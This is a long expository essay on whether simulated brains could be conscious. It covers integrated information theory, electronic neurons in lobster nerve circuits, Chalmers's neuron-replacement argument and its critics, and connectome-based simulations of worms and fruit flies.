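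IIT selects the level with the highest φs, starting from the smallest units and then considering larger ones, each of which may combine several small units and take several updates to change. A larger unit must itself have irreducible cause-effect power, since otherwise one could build an integrated whole from parts that aren't integrated. The obvious candidates in the computer are four units built around P′, Q′, R′ and S′, each changing once every eight updates. Each would need the means to work out its own next value, but the four registers share one multiplexer and one program. Marshall and colleagues report that the computer fails to reproduce the target's structure at these coarser levels too.

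Kanai and Ma dispute how this rule chooses the units. They argue that starting with the hardware elements because the machine is a digital computer relies on an outsider's classification. The system's own units might be combinations of many hardware variables. They also doubt the principle of exclusion, which allows experience at only one level, and leave open that one machine could have experiences at several levels at once. A simulated brain might then be conscious at the level of its simulated neurons, whatever the φ values of its gates.

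IIT's rule gives a definite answer, but it rests on the observation that each experience has definite borders. My experience can have borders even if some overlapping system has another experience, so the observation does not establish exclusion. Kanai and Ma don't assume exclusion, but they acknowledge that they have no rule for choosing a level. Without one, their view doesn't determine how many experiences a computer has, if any.

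### Could the computer meet Kanai and Ma's condition?

Kanai and Ma give a precise condition for when a simulation realises its target's causal structure. It requires the same kind of match under interventions as the equation from Geiger and colleagues, but it is stricter. The translation between the two systems must use only real divisions in each system's dynamics, and it must be one-to-one for states, inputs, interventions and measurements. The parts that would produce the right response to an untried change must also be active during the actual run.

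They don't apply the condition to the 117-gate computer, but the Rule 110 example is small enough to try by hand.

| Change to the circuit | Matching change to the computer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Set W to 1 in state 0011 | Set W′ to 1 at the start of a cycle | Both go to 1110 |
| Hold W at 0 | Hold W′ at 0 | Both continue in step |
| Cut the connection from X to W, so that W always reads 0 | Rewrite six of the table's 64 bits | They match only after all six changes |

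The computer succeeds when interventions set or hold values. This includes the case where the unrolled circuit failed, because a single register represents W throughout the run. But the computer has no wire from X′ to W′ to cut. That connection exists only as a pattern spread across several rows of the table. Kanai and Ma rejected the unrolled circuit because one intervention on the original required several on the copy. By the same standard, the computer fails once cuts are allowed.

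The requirement about idle parts raises a further problem. Kanai and Ma include it in reply to the philosopher Tim Maudlin, who asked why machinery that does nothing during a run should affect whether the run is conscious. Starting from 0001, the Rule 110 run uses only four of the table's 16 rows, so erasing the other 12 would not change it. But setting W′ to 1 in state 0011 sends the computer to the row for 1011, one of those 12. In the circuit, the gate that responds to this change was already working throughout the run.

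A defender could say that the registers are the parts that matter, and the computer does read and write those in every cycle. Kanai and Ma defend their own two-register machine this way. The answer then depends on whether the stored table is part of the structure or only the means of running it. The stricter reading, which counts the table as part of the structure, seems better to me. On that reading, the computer realises the circuit's states and transitions but not its connections. A functionalist who thinks that states and transitions are enough for a mind can accept this result, but one who thinks connections matter should agree with IIT about this computer, though for a different reason.

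Real simulations of brains would only be approximate, so Kanai and Ma add a second theorem, which assumes that small differences in causal structure make only small differences to consciousness. This assumption fails for φs. In one network that He and colleagues studied, an arbitrarily small drop in one unit's reliability reduced φs from 1.13 bits to 0.33, because a different cut became the least damaging. The same kind of tiny change altered the full cause-effect structure by only 0.02 percent. An approximate copy could therefore preserve almost all of the structure and still have a very different φs. IIT identifies experience with the structure, so a large change in φs need not mean a large change in experience, but it makes φs an unreliable guide to how good a copy is.

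### Hardware with a part for every part

A physical device with one component for each gate, connected as the gates are, would have no central table or shared multiplexer. If its components responded to one another as the gates do, it would satisfy Kanai and Ma's condition and have the same Φ as the circuit, so the two sides would have no reason to disagree about it.

Neuromorphic chips, which have many separate electronic neurons working in parallel, come closer to this than ordinary computers. Marshall and colleagues propose to model one, program it to simulate a small target, and compare the cause-effect structures of the two. The chip might have hardly any integrated structure, or it might have a rich structure unrelated to the target's. In the second case, the chip would have an experience according to IIT, but not the one it was simulating. The simulation would reproduce the properties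 that matter in IIT only if the chip's structure resembled the target's. The calculation is harder than for the 117-gate computer, because that computer's bottlenecks made shortcuts possible.

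## Electronic neurons in living nerve tissue

Neuromorphic chips mostly run on their own, but since the early 1990s neuroscientists have connected artificial neurons to living ones. The artificial neuron in such a hybrid circuit may be a program or a small electronic device. Researchers can replace a real neuron with the artificial one and see whether the other cells behave as before.

### The dynamic clamp

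The inside of a resting nerve cell is usually tens of millivolts more negative than the outside. The voltage changes when channels in the cell's membrane open and let ions (charged atoms) through. A brief, large jump in voltage is called a spike, and many nerve cells fire spikes in bursts.

With a technique called the dynamic clamp, a computer can imitate one of these channels, or a synapse, the connection through which one neuron affects another. An electrode measures the cell's voltage, a program works out the current that the real channel would pass at that voltage, and an electrode injects that current. The loop repeats thousands of times a second. Robinson and Kawai (1993), in *Injection of digitally synthesized synaptic conductance transients*, described an early version. The basic rule is

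injected current = g · (E − V),

where V is the measured voltage, g is the conductance (how easily current passes through the open channels) and E is the voltage at which no current flows.

An inhibitory synapse might have a conductance of 20 nanosiemens and an E of −80 millivolts. When the cell is at −50 millivolts, the rule gives a current of −0.6 nanoamps, which pulls the voltage down. The current shrinks to −0.2 nanoamps at −70 millivolts and to zero at −80. A steady injection of −0.6 nanoamps would keep pulling the cell down past −80, which no synapse of this kind could do, so the program has to keep measuring the voltage and correcting the current.

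The computer can also run a whole model neuron with its own changing voltage, and calculate the currents that the model and the living cell would pass to each other. Renaud-Le Masson, Le Masson and colleagues (1992) connected model neurons to a living network in this way in *Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons*. According to Pinto, Varona and colleagues, in *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons*, the Renaud-Le Masson group's model replaced several different neurons in a crustacean's stomach circuit, one at a time, and accurately reproduced many aspects of the circuit's rhythm.

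### A $7.50 neuron in a lobster

The stomach circuit, called the pyloric circuit, has 14 neurons in the California spiny lobster. It drives the muscles that move shredded food out of the stomach. *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality* describes how the very similar circuit in crabs works. One neuron, the anterior burster (AB), sets the pace. Direct electrical connections join it to two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons, so all three fire together. They inhibit the other neurons, which then fire in turn as they recover.

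A team at the University of California, San Diego, found that single neurons from this circuit fire irregularly when cut off from the rest. The irregular voltage could nevertheless be described with only three to five variables, although a neuron's full biology involves hundreds. The team built an electronic neuron that obeys three equations:

dx/dt = a·y + b·x² − c·x³ − d·z + I
dy/dt = e − f·x² − y
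dz/dt = μ · (S·(x + h) − z)

Here x is the neuron's voltage, y stands for fast currents through the membrane, z stands for slow ones, I is a steady input current, and the other letters are constants. Because μ is very small, z changes slowly. It builds up while the neuron fires until it ends the burst, then falls until another burst can start. The device is an analogue circuit whose voltages follow the equations continuously, so no computer has to calculate each step. According to UCSD (1999), the parts cost $7.50 at Radio Shack.

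Szucs, Varona and colleagues (2000) published the experiment in *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms*. Two members of the team, Abarbanel and Selverston (2000), explain in *Physics and Medicine* that they deliberately damaged a key neuron. The remaining neurons then oscillated irregularly and produced signals that the muscles could not have used. When the team connected the electronic neuron, the normal rhythm came back, which Abarbanel described at the time as curing lobster "epilepsy". The team recorded the voltages of the living and electronic neurons and the current between them.

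In its announcement, UCSD also credited the electronic neuron with returning the entire network to normal. Pinto and colleagues, who belonged to the same team, report more narrowly that it replaced AB in its interaction with an isolated pair of PD neurons. On that description, the device restored the pacemaker's rhythm, which is much less than controlling a lobster's stomach. UCSD also wrongly called this the first time that artificial and biological neurons had worked together in a network. Renaud-Le Masson and colleagues had achieved that seven years earlier, and this experiment's contribution was to show how simple the replacement could be.

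A regular rhythm is also fairly easy to restore. Selverston and colleagues (2000), in *Reliable circuits from irregular neurons*, found that regular pulses of negative current could steady the firing of another neuron from the same circuit. A simple source of regular pulses might therefore have produced some of the electronic neuron's effect. The pyloric rhythm also remained just as stable when researchers in 2026 used artificial synapses in dynamic-clamp software to test the effect of removing one of the circuit's strongest synapses.

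Pinto and colleagues connected two of the electronic neurons and varied the strength of the connection, including negative strengths, which push the two voltages apart and do not occur in nature. They compared the results with an earlier experiment on two living neurons, in which the experimenters had to cancel a natural connection of about 200 nanosiemens before they could make the total negative. Both pairs fired their bursts together when the total connection was sufficiently positive, and in alternation when it was negative. Pinto and colleagues also connected a four-equation version of the device to a living PD neuron. The bursts again lined up or alternated as expected, but the individual spikes did not line up.

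This is better evidence than a restored rhythm because the experimenters changed the connection and the artificial and living cells responded alike. It suggests that the electronic neuron shares some of the real neuron's causal structure, at the level of the cell's voltage. But the match was only qualitative, and the living pair had been tested at far fewer connection strengths.

### What the electrodes add

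Even an accurate model neuron can't move ions in the lobster without electrodes. The electrodes and amplifiers turn the model's output into a current that a cell can respond to. Pinto and colleagues also built an adjustable amplifier that scaled and shifted the electronic neuron's signal until it resembled that of the cell they were using, because even neurons from the same part of a lobster can have quite different waveforms.

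Reyes-Sánchez, Elices and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic calibration for hybrid circuits of living and artificial neurons*, point out that the time scales usually need matching too. Making all these adjustments by hand is slow, and the living tissue survives for only a limited time. A successful replacement is therefore partly due to the interface and the people who adjusted it.

The interface also reproduces only the electrical effect of an ion channel. An electrode can supply the right amount of current without supplying the right ions. When a real channel lets in calcium, for example, the calcium changes the voltage and also sets off chemical reactions inside the cell.

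Some hybrids can use a simpler interface because signals travel in only one direction. *Artificial Nervous Systems*, a review of the field, describes an artificial nerve attached to a cockroach's leg. A sensor turned pressure into electrical pulses, a synapse-like device added them up, and the amplified signal moved the leg. Greater pressure on the sensor made the leg swing further. In *Generation of Locomotor-Like Activity in the Isolated Rat Spinal Cord*, a digital chip generated an alternating rhythm and stimulated two sites in a newborn rat's spinal cord, which responded with the left-right alternation of walking. These devices show that artificial signals can control living tissue, but a device that replaces a neuron in a circuit must also respond to signals from the tissue.

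An electronic neuron may have to keep responding for a long time. Prinz and Marder, in *Coupling a model neuron to a rhythmic biological circuit*, added a model neuron to the lobster's pyloric circuit, which slowed the rhythm. Over the following hours, the living part of the circuit sped up in response. A device with fixed constants cannot make such slow adjustments, so it could match a neuron for a minute but not for a day.

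### Replacing every neuron

UCSD's stated next step was to replace the lobster's neurons with electronic ones, one after another. Chalmers had already used the same procedure, applied to a human brain, as an argument that silicon could be conscious. It runs as follows:

1. An electronic device could give the same outputs as a neuron for every possible input.
2. If such devices replaced a person's neurons one by one, with the same connections, the brain's functional organisation would stay the same. The person would go on behaving as before, and would describe their experience in the same words.
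3. If the person had no experience at the end, then it either vanished suddenly at some point or faded gradually.
4. It is hard to believe that replacing a single neuron could switch off a full conscious life.
5. It is also hard to believe in fading. Partway through, the person would have only dim experiences but would sincerely describe them as vivid, while reasoning perfectly well about everything else.
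6. Experience therefore persists to the end.

The dancing qualia argument concerns whether the silicon brain's experiences could differ from the original's, whereas this one concerns whether it would have any. Both assume that people could not be so badly wrong about their own minds. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth relays the philosopher Ned Block's objection that this assumption begs the question. If consciousness depends on biological material, experience would change as the material was replaced, and the person might not notice. Anyone who already holds that view can accept that experience would fade and reject the fifth step.

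The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta objects to the first step. In a passage quoted in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, she argues that a perfect input-output equivalent of a neuron "would have to be something more like a duplicate", much more than the electronic parts Chalmers imagines.

Seth gives two examples of why this matters. Neurons use nitric oxide as a signal, a gas that passes straight through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement would need to detect it at an enormous number of places. Some spikes also seem to protect the neuron that fires them from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. The timing of these spikes therefore depends partly on the neuron's metabolism, the chemistry that keeps it alive. To match the neuron in every situation, a device would have to take account of that chemistry.

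The lobster experiments only partly address Chirimuuta's objection. An electronic neuron based on three equations was enough to restore a rhythm, so most of the missing neuron's chemistry didn't matter for that purpose over that period. But the first step of Chalmers's argument requires the replacement to match the original neuron's response to every input, and the electronic neuron could not detect nitric oxide or run short of oxygen. Chalmers could require less than a perfect match. Real neurons do not respond identically every time, so a replacement that stays within a neuron's own variation should be good enough, as it is for an emulated games console.

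Chirimuuta's conclusion also seems a little too strong. To give the right outputs, the device would have to sense and release the right chemicals, and perhaps use as much oxygen and sugar as a neuron, since its neighbours share the supply. So its surface would have to be nearly a duplicate of the neuron's. But its interior could still be a computer that calculates what the neuron's metabolism would have done, because input-output equivalence does not require the same inner parts.

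### Are neuromorphic chips duplicates?

Brinz's account of duplication gives a way to check how close existing hardware comes. Because duplication is relative to a model, Brinz takes a detailed model of a mammal's brain, with a million neurons and half a billion synapses, and derives six criteria. A duplicate of the brain relative to this model must have

- vast numbers of parts with the electrical properties of neurons and synapses,
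- neurons that spike,
- ion transport as the process that drives them,
- synapses that respond to dopamine and enzymes,
- synapses whose strength changes over both short and long periods, and
- the right connections between all these parts.

Existing devices meet each criterion except perhaps the last, but no single device comes close to meeting them all. A silicon neuron from 1991 spikes much like a real one, though its voltages are about ten times larger. Another device has a synapse that responds to dopamine from living cells. The lobster's electronic neuron spikes and fits into a circuit, but it runs on ordinary electronic components, with no ion transport. By these criteria it is not a duplicate of the biological cell, even though it did part of the cell's job.

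Perhaps only the brain's computations need duplicating. Brinz allows this and relaxes the criteria accordingly. Any measurable quantity will then do, whether or not it occurs in a brain, as long as it rises and falls in proportion to the model's variable. The parts must also act on one another directly wherever the model connects them. For a simple model of a neural network, this gives the following results:

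| Type of chip | Activity of a neuron | Strength of a synapse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | A pattern of bits | A pattern of bits | A simulation only |
| Analogue | A voltage, current or rate of spikes | Must also be a measurable quantity, which depends on the design | Meets the condition for activity |
| Analogue with memristors | A voltage, current or rate of spikes | The resistance of a memristor | A possible duplicate of a small network |

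A memristor is a component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it, so it can store the strength of a synapse as a physical quantity. A digital chip stores the strength as a code. When a stored number rises from 7 to 8, for example, its bits change from 0111 to 1000, so the number of charged memory cells falls from three to one. Brinz therefore counts a toy neural network made of wooden levers, strings and pulleys as a duplicate, and a laptop running the same network as a simulation.

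One objection is that "representing the number 8" could be a real, higher-level property of the memory, as temperature is of moving molecules. Brinz replies that temperatures have a natural order, while the order of bit patterns depends on human convention. The dynamic clamp is a difficult case for this reply because, once engineers have built the converter between the computer and the electrode, a larger stored number produces a larger current in the cell, however people interpret the bits. Brinz's point about the forest fire simulated on a laptop is harder to answer, and it applies here too, since the memory cells representing connected neurons need not be connected themselves.

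### Shanahan's twin

Integrated information theory seems to imply that consciousness would fade during the replacement. In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London uses this procedure to argue against the theory's supporters. He imagines tiny robots that read the signals arriving at each neuron, send them to an outside computer and deliver the computer's output to the neighbouring cells. This amounts to a dynamic clamp on every neuron in the brain. As the connections between replaced neurons also move into the computer, the brain loses the physical feedback loops that give it a high Φ, the theory's measure of consciousness.

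The imaginary patient is Giulio Tononi, who devised the theory, and who doesn't know about the operation. Afterwards, "Twin Tononi" still defends the theory and insists that he is conscious. Then someone shows him a scan of his head. He can refuse to believe the scan, admit that he is not conscious, or give up the claim that a simulated brain feels nothing. Shanahan expects him to give up the claim, because he is as sure of his own consciousness as the original Tononi was.

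Tononi could reply that the twin is mistaken. Shanahan then supposes that the operation is reversible and that somebody offers Tononi $10,000 to let the twin be tortured, on condition that the memory is erased before the biological brain takes over again. If the twin feels nothing, Tononi would gain the money without causing any suffering, but Shanahan thinks nobody would accept the offer.

That is probably right, but a refusal does not show that the theory is false, because someone who was 90 percent sure that the twin felt nothing would still be wise to refuse. Shanahan's argument about self-knowledge is stronger. People don't find out that they are conscious by measuring their Φ, and a high Φ plays no part in causing them to say that they are conscious. The original and the twin make the same claim for matching reasons, so it is hard to see why only one of them should be entitled to it.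 Shanahan acknowledges that functionalism faces the same problem, since people cannot inspect their brain's functional organisation either, and does not present the argument as a defence of functionalism.

### Lerchner on computation and experience

*The Abstraction Fallacy*, by Alexander Lerchner, would rule out experience in a simulated brain without relying on Φ. Lerchner holds that physical states count as symbols only for a mapmaker who already has experiences, so computation depends on experience and cannot produce it. On this view, a program can simulate a conscious system, but a system would need the right physical constitution to be conscious.

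Critics reply that the argument assumes what it needs to prove. The dispute is over whether something can sort the world into meaningful states without having experiences, and Lerchner builds the answer into the definition of a mapmaker. If the mapmaker is a process in the brain, a machine might carry out that process too. Some add that symbols do affect the world, since a program can close a robot's gripper.

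Lerchner answers the gripper example by distinguishing effects that a symbol has through its physical vehicle, such as a voltage, from effects that depend on its content. A robot's gripper closes because of the voltage, whatever the voltage stands for. Lerchner also denies that the argument favours biology, because it allows that an artificial system with the right physical constitution could be conscious.

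The hybrid circuits fit Lerchner's description of vehicles well. The PD neurons respond to the size of the injected current, not to the equations used to calculate it. But they respond to a living neuron's current in the same way, so the distinction does not yet separate brains from machines. Lerchner needs an independent reason to think that content has causal effects in a brain but never in a computer. The critics' charge of circularity therefore seems fair.

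### Chips that correct themselves, and cells that keep themselves alive

Johannes Kleiner and Tim Ludwig, whose 2023 work Seth cites, assume that consciousness affects how a system's physical states change over time. Engineers design and test digital chips to change state exactly as the computation requires and to suppress any deviation, so a chip would also suppress any effect that consciousness itself had on it. Kleiner and Ludwig prove that, on these assumptions, an AI system running on such a chip cannot be conscious.

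The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that consciousness would make the system do something that the computation alone would not. Functionalists reject this because they think consciousness has its effects through the computation, so that a chip that carries out the computation correctly leaves nothing out. The theorem also depends on error suppression, so it is a weaker argument against analogue devices such as the lobster's electronic neuron, whose components are accurate only to about 5 percent.

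Seth thinks that consciousness may depend on being alive. Seth defends a version of this view called biological naturalism, which holds that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them, and that life need not be based on carbon. One argument is that brains, unlike computers, do not separate software from hardware. A neuron's activity continually changes its connections, chemistry and structure, while the cell keeps rebuilding itself. Seth sees no good reason to treat these processes as mere support for a computation. Seth argues that artificial consciousness would become more plausible as machines become more like brains or more like living things.

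Seth also draws on an argument about energy. Ordinary computers use energy to keep every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0, which allows the same program to run on any machine. Brains use too little energy to do this, so if they compute at all, their computations are probably tied to the particular tissue that carries them out. Thompson's evolved circuit, which Seth mentions, was similarly tied to its chip.

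This is evidence about how brains work, but weaker evidence about what else could do the same work. An inefficient machine can sometimes produce the same result as an efficient one. Seth accepts that none of these arguments disproves computational functionalism, but presents them as reasons not to take it for granted.

### What more replacements could settle

Experiments can partly test Seth's claim that a neuron's function cannot be separated from its biology. In a properly working computer, the program's state is enough to predict what it will do next, without any details of the transistors. Seth notes that researchers now have ways to measure how far this is true of a system such as a brain.

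Hybrid circuits could test this more directly. If researchers replaced all 14 neurons in the lobster's stomach circuit with three-equation devices, they could check whether the rhythm still responded normally to hormones, temperature and hours of disturbance. If it didn't, they could add calcium or another missing process to the model and see which addition restored the normal response. The results would show how much of a neuron's biology this circuit needs to function. They would also bear on Chirimuuta's objection and the first step of Chalmers's argument, though a lobster's stomach circuit is very different from a human cortex.

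The same method would be hard to apply to experience, even in a person who could describe it. If a patient with an artificial patch of visual cortex said that colours had faded, the most likely explanation would be that the patch was not working exactly as the old tissue did. Engineers would adjust it until the patient stopped complaining. Chalmers would then say that the colours had come back, but Block could say that the patient still saw faded colours and had only stopped reporting it.

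## Simulated worms and flies

In a simulated animal, the neurons, muscles and ground are all artificial, whereas an electronic neuron in a lobster's stomach circuit works among living cells that supply the rest of the rhythm. Much of the work on simulated animals concerns the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and the fruit fly, because researchers have for each a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

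### Why the worm's wiring was not enough

The worm has 302 neurons, each with a recognisable counterpart in other worms. Biologists published most of its connectome in 1986. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, the map still had a large gap in the nerve cord along the belly, and some researchers filled it by assuming that the neurons they had traced were typical of the rest.

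Even a complete connectome leaves out much of what a simulation needs. It gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strongly they act, and often not whether they excite or inhibit. The neuron AFD, for example, has the chemistry to inhibit its neighbour AIY, but it excites AIY because it also releases small signalling molecules called neuropeptides. These can drift to cells that have no synapse with the neuron that released them. Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016), in *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, mapped some of these signals, most of which travel outside the synaptic wiring. A later draft map, *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, shows that neuropeptide signalling forms a dense network.

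Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how much these omissions matter. They held 113 worms still, activated one neuron at a time with light, and recorded which other neurons responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head, and found a reliable response in 6 percent. They then simulated the same stimulations with a model built from the connectome.

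The model correctly predicted that some pairs of neurons would tend to respond more strongly than others. But its predictions of the size of each response had an R² below zero, which means guessing the average every time would have been more accurate. Agreement was still poor after the researchers fitted the strength and sign of every existing connection to the measurements. It improved somewhat in mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally, which suggests that wireless signals caused part of the mismatch. Three types of neuron that were not expected to respond to a cell called RID responded strongly in normal worms, but weakly or not at all in the mutants.

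The worms were genetically modified and sluggish, and the model's assumptions about timing may be wrong. However, some of the disagreement doesn't depend on a model, since many pairs of neurons with direct synapses between them showed no detectable signal.

### Giving the worm a body

A worm's movements change what its neurons sense, so a simulated nervous system also needs a body. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) introduced the international OpenWorm project, which set out to simulate both. A later overview, also called *OpenWorm*, describes how the project connected c302, a set of tools for modelling the neurons, to Sibernetic, a simulation of the worm's soft body in fluid or gel. The project aimed to give biologists a platform for trying out changes, such as removing synapses, before or alongside real experiments.

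BAAIWorm, a more recent model, has 136 neurons with realistic shapes and ion channels. According to *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (2024), the network had the right structure when first assembled, but its activity was not realistic until the researchers optimised it. The optimised network then made a simulated body zigzag towards an attractive target, as real worms do. Because the network was optimised first, the zigzag is only weak evidence of what the wiring alone would do.

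A model can also predict a worm's movements from neural activity without including how the neurons are connected. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) describes one that learned the relation between neural activity and body shape from recordings. Each recording covered only some of the neurons, so the researchers treated the neurons as independent of one another once the behaviour was known. The model has no connections between neurons, so it cannot be used to simulate cutting one.

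*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* uses a more demanding test, which stimulates the simulated neurons one at a time and compares the responses with those that Randi and colleagues measured in living worms. This checks the model's causal structure as well as its output.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fruit fly's brain has over 400 times as many neurons as the worm, but a very simple model of it has done surprisingly well. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons and gave them all the same electrical properties. With time in milliseconds and voltages in millivolts, each neuron follows two equations:

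dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20
dg/dt = −g / 5

Here v is the neuron's voltage, which rests at −52, and g is the input still acting on it. When a neighbour fires, g rises by 0.275 for every synapse between the two if the neighbour's predicted transmitter is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. If v passes −45, the neuron fires and returns to −52. Solving the equations shows that a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire, so most neurons need several inputs close together in time.

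The synapse counts come from the connectome, and software predicts the transmitters from the microscope images. The other numbers come from earlier studies, except 0.275, the only one the researchers adjusted themselves.

The model's neurons are silent until someone activates a few of them. When Shiu and colleagues made the sugar-sensing neurons fire at 100 spikes a second, the signal reached MN9, a motor neuron that helps to extend the fly's mouthparts, in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths, the signal reached MN9 in only 1 of 100 runs.

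The researchers also tested the predictions in living flies, using genetic changes that let light switch chosen neurons on or off. In the largest test, they activated 106 types of neuron one at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would extend the mouthparts, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. The model was right about 101 types, while always predicting no movement would have been right about 92. Across all 164 predictions they could check, 91 percent were correct. Excluding this test, 84 percent were correct.

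Some of the correct predictions were unexpected. Biologists had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that they would suppress feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar, and living flies behaved that way. The model also correctly predicted that one group of touch neurons would barely activate a cell despite having 78 synapses onto it.

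The model wrongly predicted that a neuron called Phantom would have no effect on feeding. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron, so it may work by reducing that neuron's inhibition of others, but the model has no baseline activity, so there is no inhibition to reduce. The model was also wrong about another neuron, Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides that the model leaves out.

### Where the walking comes from

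In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, drew wide attention with a video of a simulated fly. The fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, though Shiu told the magazine that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

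The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), explains what each part of the simulation does. The brain is the 2024 model, and it exchanges signals with a published model of a fly's body every 15 milliseconds. Simulated food and dust activate taste and touch neurons. A few of the brain's output neurons then control turning, speed, grooming and feeding, and the team chose the influence of these neurons by hand. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The fly also has a simulated visual system, but the company calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects behaviour.

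The brain map therefore helps determine when the fly turns or grooms, while the trained controllers produce the realistic walking. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed that such walking proves little about the brain. They used a simulated worm connectome to control a fly's body. Signals from the body's 148 sensors went to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. The researchers then trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs, and the fly walked realistically.

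The paper says that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well, but a reviewer pointed out that this had not been tested. Another reviewer noted that worms also move rhythmically, so their circuits may have contributed a useful rhythm, and that a task such as navigating by sight might be harder to train. These are good reasons not to call the worm network useless, but a realistic walk still doesn't show that a fly's brain is producing it.

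Training can also shape more of the model. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the fly connectome as the layout of a controller that learns to move the body. In September 2026, after the release of a connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, hobbyists posted videos of "fly brains" playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations with available code lacked a complete loop from sensation to movement. The program that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had been trained on one track, did not work on others, and made little use of its visual input.

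### A fly without training

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, simulated 172,433 neurons from the brain and nerve cord of one female fly without training the network. They kept the 2024 model's equations and parameters unchanged. Two hand-written rules connected the network to a simulated body. One made sensory neurons fire in response to odours and approaching objects, and the other converted neural activity into steps and turns. The simulated fly had to find 32 odour sources among walls in nine arenas.

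| Version | Share of sources reached |
|---|---|
| Wiring as mapped | 95% |
| Same number and signs of connections per neuron, but different partners | 18% |
| Mushroom body removed | 11% |
| Random walk at the fly's speed | 7% |

The mushroom body is the part of the brain where flies learn about odours. The researchers also replayed the successful flies' leg commands from a slightly rotated starting position, with the senses disconnected. The replays reached only 2 percent of the sources, so the flies were steering by their senses rather than following a fixed route.

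These results show that the wiring matters, but it played only a small part in this task. The hand-written rule already compares the odour on the fly's left and right. The mushroom body only supplies a number for how attractive the odour is, which scales the turn. In another arena, a fly without a mushroom body reached none of three odour sources, but it reached all three in every run when the researchers fixed the number at about its normal value. The intact mushroom body's output also hardly changed from run to run, so a constant could replace it here. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not show that the connectome computes the turn.

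Their tests outside the body reveal more about the wiring. They stimulated 15 pathways with known roles, and seven met criteria written down in advance. One failure involved the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump. In living flies, an electrical connection joins it to a jump muscle's motor neuron. The connectome leaves out this connection, and adding a substitute restored the response. But two of the seven successes were steering pathways that made the legs work harder on the stimulated side. In the simulated body this turns the fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it.

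Any odour also activated about 68 percent of the main cells in the model's mushroom body, compared with 5 to 10 percent in real flies. When the researchers simulated a punishment signal that weakens certain synapses, the simulated fly learned to avoid the odour whether or not the odour was present during training. After they cut one class of synapses to 15 percent of its mapped strength, the fly learned only when odour and punishment came together. They chose that setting to match measurements from living flies, so this result does not come from the wiring alone.

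The fly models therefore owe different things to the map:

| Model | From the connectome | Fitted or adjusted | Link to the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiu and colleagues | Fly brain connections | Strength of one synapse | None |
| Eon Systems | The same brain model | Visual model fitted to a task | Hand-chosen signals and trained walking controllers |
| Brunton and colleagues | Worm connections | Nothing within the worm network | Random sensory links and a trained motor network |
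| Minnick and colleagues | Fly brain and nerve cord connections | Nothing new, except one class of synapses in some learning tests | Two hand-written rules and the body model's gait |

Computers can already simulate much larger networks. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes trial simulations that use simplified neurons and approach the size of a human brain. The researchers consider the lack of data a more basic limit than the hardware. If nobody knows how a person's neurons are connected, there is no particular reason to expect a simulation with the same number of neurons to behave like that person.

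### Different settings, same activity

Recording more activity would help, but Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings often can't determine a model's settings. Suppose that neurons A and B both connect to C, and that A and B always fire together during the recording. Three models with different connection strengths then give C exactly the same input:

| Strength from A | Strength from B | Input to C when both fire | Input to C when A is silenced |
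|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | −2 | 4 | −2 |

The recording fits all three models, even though B excites C in two of them and inhibits it in the third. Silencing A is enough to tell them apart. In a brain, many neurons tend to fire together, so many combinations of settings can fit the same recording. The problem also arises in the lobster's stomach circuit, where models with very different settings can produce nearly the same rhythm.

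A video is even weaker evidence, because many patterns of neural activity can produce the same steps. A model fitted to a video may do well on it but fail in situations the video did not include. Shiu and colleagues' tests on 106 types of neuron are more convincing than the walking fly because each test changed one part of a living brain and compared the effect with a prediction. But testing neurons one at a time can miss effects that occur only when several act together, and Randi and colleagues say future experiments should stimulate several at once.

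### Simulating one particular animal

Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for a model that produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the brain, at a chosen level of detail. They call a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would have the memory or report that it didn't.

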